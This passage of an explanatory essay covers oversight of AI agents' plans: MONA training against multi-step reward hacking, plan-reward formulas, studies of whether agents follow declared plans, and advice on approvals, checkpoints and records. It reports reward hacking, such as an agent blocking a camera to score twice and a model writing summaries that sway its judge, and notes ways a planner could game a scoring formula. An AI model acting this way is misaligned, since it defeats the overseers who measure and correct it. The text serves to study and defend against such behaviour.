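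The last setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network agent from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

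Both kinds of training used the same step rewards, so supervising each step wasn't enough to prevent the cheating. The difference was whether an early step got credit for later rewards.

### The cost of MONA

Training with MONA almost always produces less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total. This was an advantage in the programming task, where the measured reward was misleading. But a planner trained this way also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts took it for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who had never heard of continuous copying would probably give the live-copy plan a low rating, and the planner would stop proposing it however well it worked.

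The overseer's foresight doesn't strictly limit the planner's performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn from the next situation, the trained planner does at least as well as the expert. At every step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An overseer can also find it easier to check which step is best than to think of it.

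Worse foresight does make a worse agent. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the grid game, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, and this longer horizon made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still worked without cheating, but a developer would have to find it. In a real task, the developer may not notice that the horizon is too long, because MONA is meant to prevent cheating that the overseer can't detect.

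Approval based on observed results can bring the hacking back. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result became the approval for that summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out this kind of approval, including the rollout labels of *Math-Shepherd*, which score a step by the results of trial runs from it. An overseer should instead approve a step because it looks useful.

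Few overseers have time to approve every training step themselves, so a learned model will usually have to do it. Heath tried this in the grid game, with one classifier predicting intended behaviour and another predicting cheating. The reward was the difference between their predictions. The best version never cheated in the test but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so a longer run might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

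If the planner writes the whole plan in one reply, the plan is a single step. MONA only prevents hacks that take several steps, so the planner can still learn to write a long, persuasive plan with a flaw in it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a long plan, that could mean approving an outline first and then each part in turn.

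MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for those systems. They developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can't reliably judge.

### Rewarding the structure of a research plan

Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, also keep later results out of the planner's reward, but for a different reason. They train models to answer research questions by searching the web and writing a report. If only the report is rewarded, they can't tell whether a low score came from a bad plan or poor execution. So they train the planner first, with a reward that never depends on the report.

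The planner writes its plan as a graph. Some nodes are web searches, others summarise evidence from several searches, and one final node writes the answer. The planner sees the search results and can revise the graph once. The revised graph then gets the reward

$$R_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}]\,\bigl(\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 Q + \lambda_3 E\bigr),$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. A graph is valid if it is connected, has no loops and has exactly one answer node, and an invalid graph gets nothing. $C$ measures how closely the text of the plan matches a rubric that a language model wrote for the question. $Q$ measures whether the searches match the rubric and differ from each other. $E$ rewards many searches, evidence that feeds more than one summary, and summaries that draw on more than one source.

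The resulting 8-billion-parameter system beat comparable open systems by 5.1 to 8.0 points on benchmarks of long research answers. Hussain and colleagues report that each part of the planner's reward contributed. Letting the planner see search results is a sensible compromise, because the planner can then drop a search that finds nothing but still gets no credit for the final report.

Scoring plans with a fixed formula takes less effort and is more consistent than relying on an overseer's foresight, but the formula has fixed gaps. $C$ compares meanings numerically, so it can detect that a plan mentions a topic but not that it deals with the topic well. Part of $E$ is $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ searches, which rises from 0.80 for five searches to 0.95 for twenty, so adding a search always increases it slightly. A planner could also raise its score by connecting every search to two summaries, whether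 or not both need the evidence. An overseer using a reward like this should regularly read some of the highest-scoring plans, since such tricks would appear there.

### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Approving a plan is useful only if the agent follows it. In the simplest arrangement, the approved plan is just text in the agent's prompt. The agent picks one action at a time in response to what it observes, and nothing forces it to take the next step of the plan.

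*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* measures how often agents depart from their plans in this arrangement. It tests three open models from 2026 on household tasks in a text world, software repairs and two sets of web tasks. A program checks whether each declared step matches an action, in the declared order, and allows any number of extra actions in between. Agents kept to their plans in 12 to 45% of runs, depending on the model, on the household tasks, the repairs and one set of web tasks, and in 42 to 68% of runs on the other web tasks.

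Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough because it's often debatable whether a run followed its plan. Two people who checked 100 runs agreed on 71 of them, and the program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

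Leaving a plan can be reasonable, since an agent may find the mug before it reaches the cupboard it planned to search. Extra actions are more worrying for an overseer, because an agent could complete every approved step in order, delete a folder along the way, and still pass this check.

The study's model judge, which never sees the record of execution, rated each plan from 0 to 3 using only the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. This is close to an overseer's position before approval. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the household tasks:

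| How the agent used its plan | Judged quality | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 2.84 | 48% |
| Fixed plan, followed step by step | 2.75 | 55% |
| One step at a time, revising the rest | 2.84 | 64% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 2.72 | 85% |
| Several plans tried, best run chosen | 2.53 | 91% |

The plans in the first and third rows got the same rating, but one group of agents completed a third more tasks. Within each arrangement, better-rated plans were hardly more likely to succeed, with correlations no higher than 0.18. The judge rated most plans near the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish them. Trying several plans also gave the agent extra attempts, but choosing the best of three runs without a plan did not fully close the gap. An overseer can still use such a rating to reject obviously bad plans, but a high rating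 is a poor predictor of success.

In every row but the first, a program controls the order of work, so the agent can't skip ahead. This makes an approval more meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that each step works. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash handed subgoals to workers, it finished 81% of its planned steps within the action limit, but finished the whole plan in only 37% of tasks.

### People as reviewers and authors of plans

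People can also trust plans too much. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step in a simulation. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution, but people easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. Asking users to approve a plan is therefore weak protection by itself.

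A person can also write the plan instead of reviewing one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a model to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. When people wrote its plans, the model could collect diamonds, the game's hardest goal, which it couldn't do alone. This worked only after reinforcement learning had taught the model to make and follow its own plans. Training it to imitate another model's plans wasn't enough. An overseer who wants an agent to keep to a plan may therefore need a model that was rewarded in training for following plans.

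The same study suggests that agents shouldn't reconsider their plans constantly. Without extra training, a larger model did better when it planned at intervals than when it planned before every action or never planned. Plans go out of date, but constant replanning makes an agent switch back and forth between goals. Frequent replanning also takes up the overseer's time if each new plan needs approval.

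### What to approve

The overseer should approve more than a list of steps. For the database move, the approval should also state what must stay true (no customer loses data), which tools and accounts the agent may use, what the plan assumes (no other program changes the records), and what the agent must not do without permission. The last item is there because a list of steps doesn't rule out extra actions.

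If the plan is only an outline and some ways of filling it in would be unacceptable, the overseer should ask for more detail or add a limit, such as "keep the old server until I have seen the comparison".

### Which changes need fresh approval

Asking about every change would tire the overseer and slow the agent down. A reasonable rule is to require new approval when a change affects one of the reasons the overseer accepted the plan.

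| What happens during the move | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The copying stalls | Restart it and record this |
| A second record count seems worthwhile | Do it and record this |
| The usual copying tool fails, but another is available | Ask, because the new tool may treat accented letters differently |
| The third machine is full, so the backup would have to go on the new server | Ask, because one fault could then destroy both copies |
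| The new server is short of space, and deleting old files would help | Ask, because the plan doesn't include deleting them |
| The company decides that the shop must stay open | Stop and write a new plan |

Model judges sometimes keep rewarding the original plan after the user has changed the request. It's therefore safer for the overseer to withdraw the old approval explicitly than to rely on the agent or a judge to detect that it no longer applies.

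### Where to place checkpoints

The most important checkpoint comes just before an irreversible step. Others belong where the agent can first test an assumption, and after any result that differs from the plan's predictions. The overnight plan needs a checkpoint between counting the records and wiping the old server. At that point, the overseer should see evidence, such as fifty customer names from each server side by side, not just the agent's statement that the copy succeeded.

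Judging by the figures on plan-following, an agent can easily skip a checkpoint that exists only in the prompt, so the company should withhold the password for wiping the server until someone has approved that step.

Sometimes the overseer can also make a step less urgent. If the company keeps the old server until customers have received their next monthly invoice, Zoë will report her garbled name while the original still exists. This costs an extra month of hosting but protects the company even if every reviewer missed the problem.

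### What to record

Later results can improve a judge only if someone can compare them with what the judge believed at the time. For each plan, the overseer should keep:

- the exact plan and the information the judge saw
- the verdict, the reasons for it, and the version of the judge and criteria
- a few predictions with probabilities, such as "98% likely that every record is intact"
- every change to the plan, and who approved it
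- the result, including problems that appear weeks later
- whether a failure came from the plan, from the way the agent carried it out, or from bad luck

Without the record of changes, the judge could get the blame for a plan the agent never followed, or the credit for a backup the agent added on its own.

Rare faults can take many runs to appear. If each move under the no-backup plan had a 2% chance of garbling the names, a company that carried out the plan fifty times would still have a 36% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. The overseer should therefore investigate near misses too, and rehearse dangerous failures on test copies. Nobody finds out whether rejected plans would have worked, so the overseer should also try a few of them in a safe copy of the system to see whether the judge is turning away good ideas.

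Learning from results is in tension with MONA's rule against using them as rewards. If the company automatically retrained its judge on every result, and then trained its planner on the judge's scores, results would indirectly affect the planner's reward. The planner could again learn to produce whatever looks successful when the company checks. It's safer to have a person work out why a plan failed and then change the criteria for future plans. After Zoë's complaint, that person might add a requirement that every migration keep a restorable backup until customers have checked their details.
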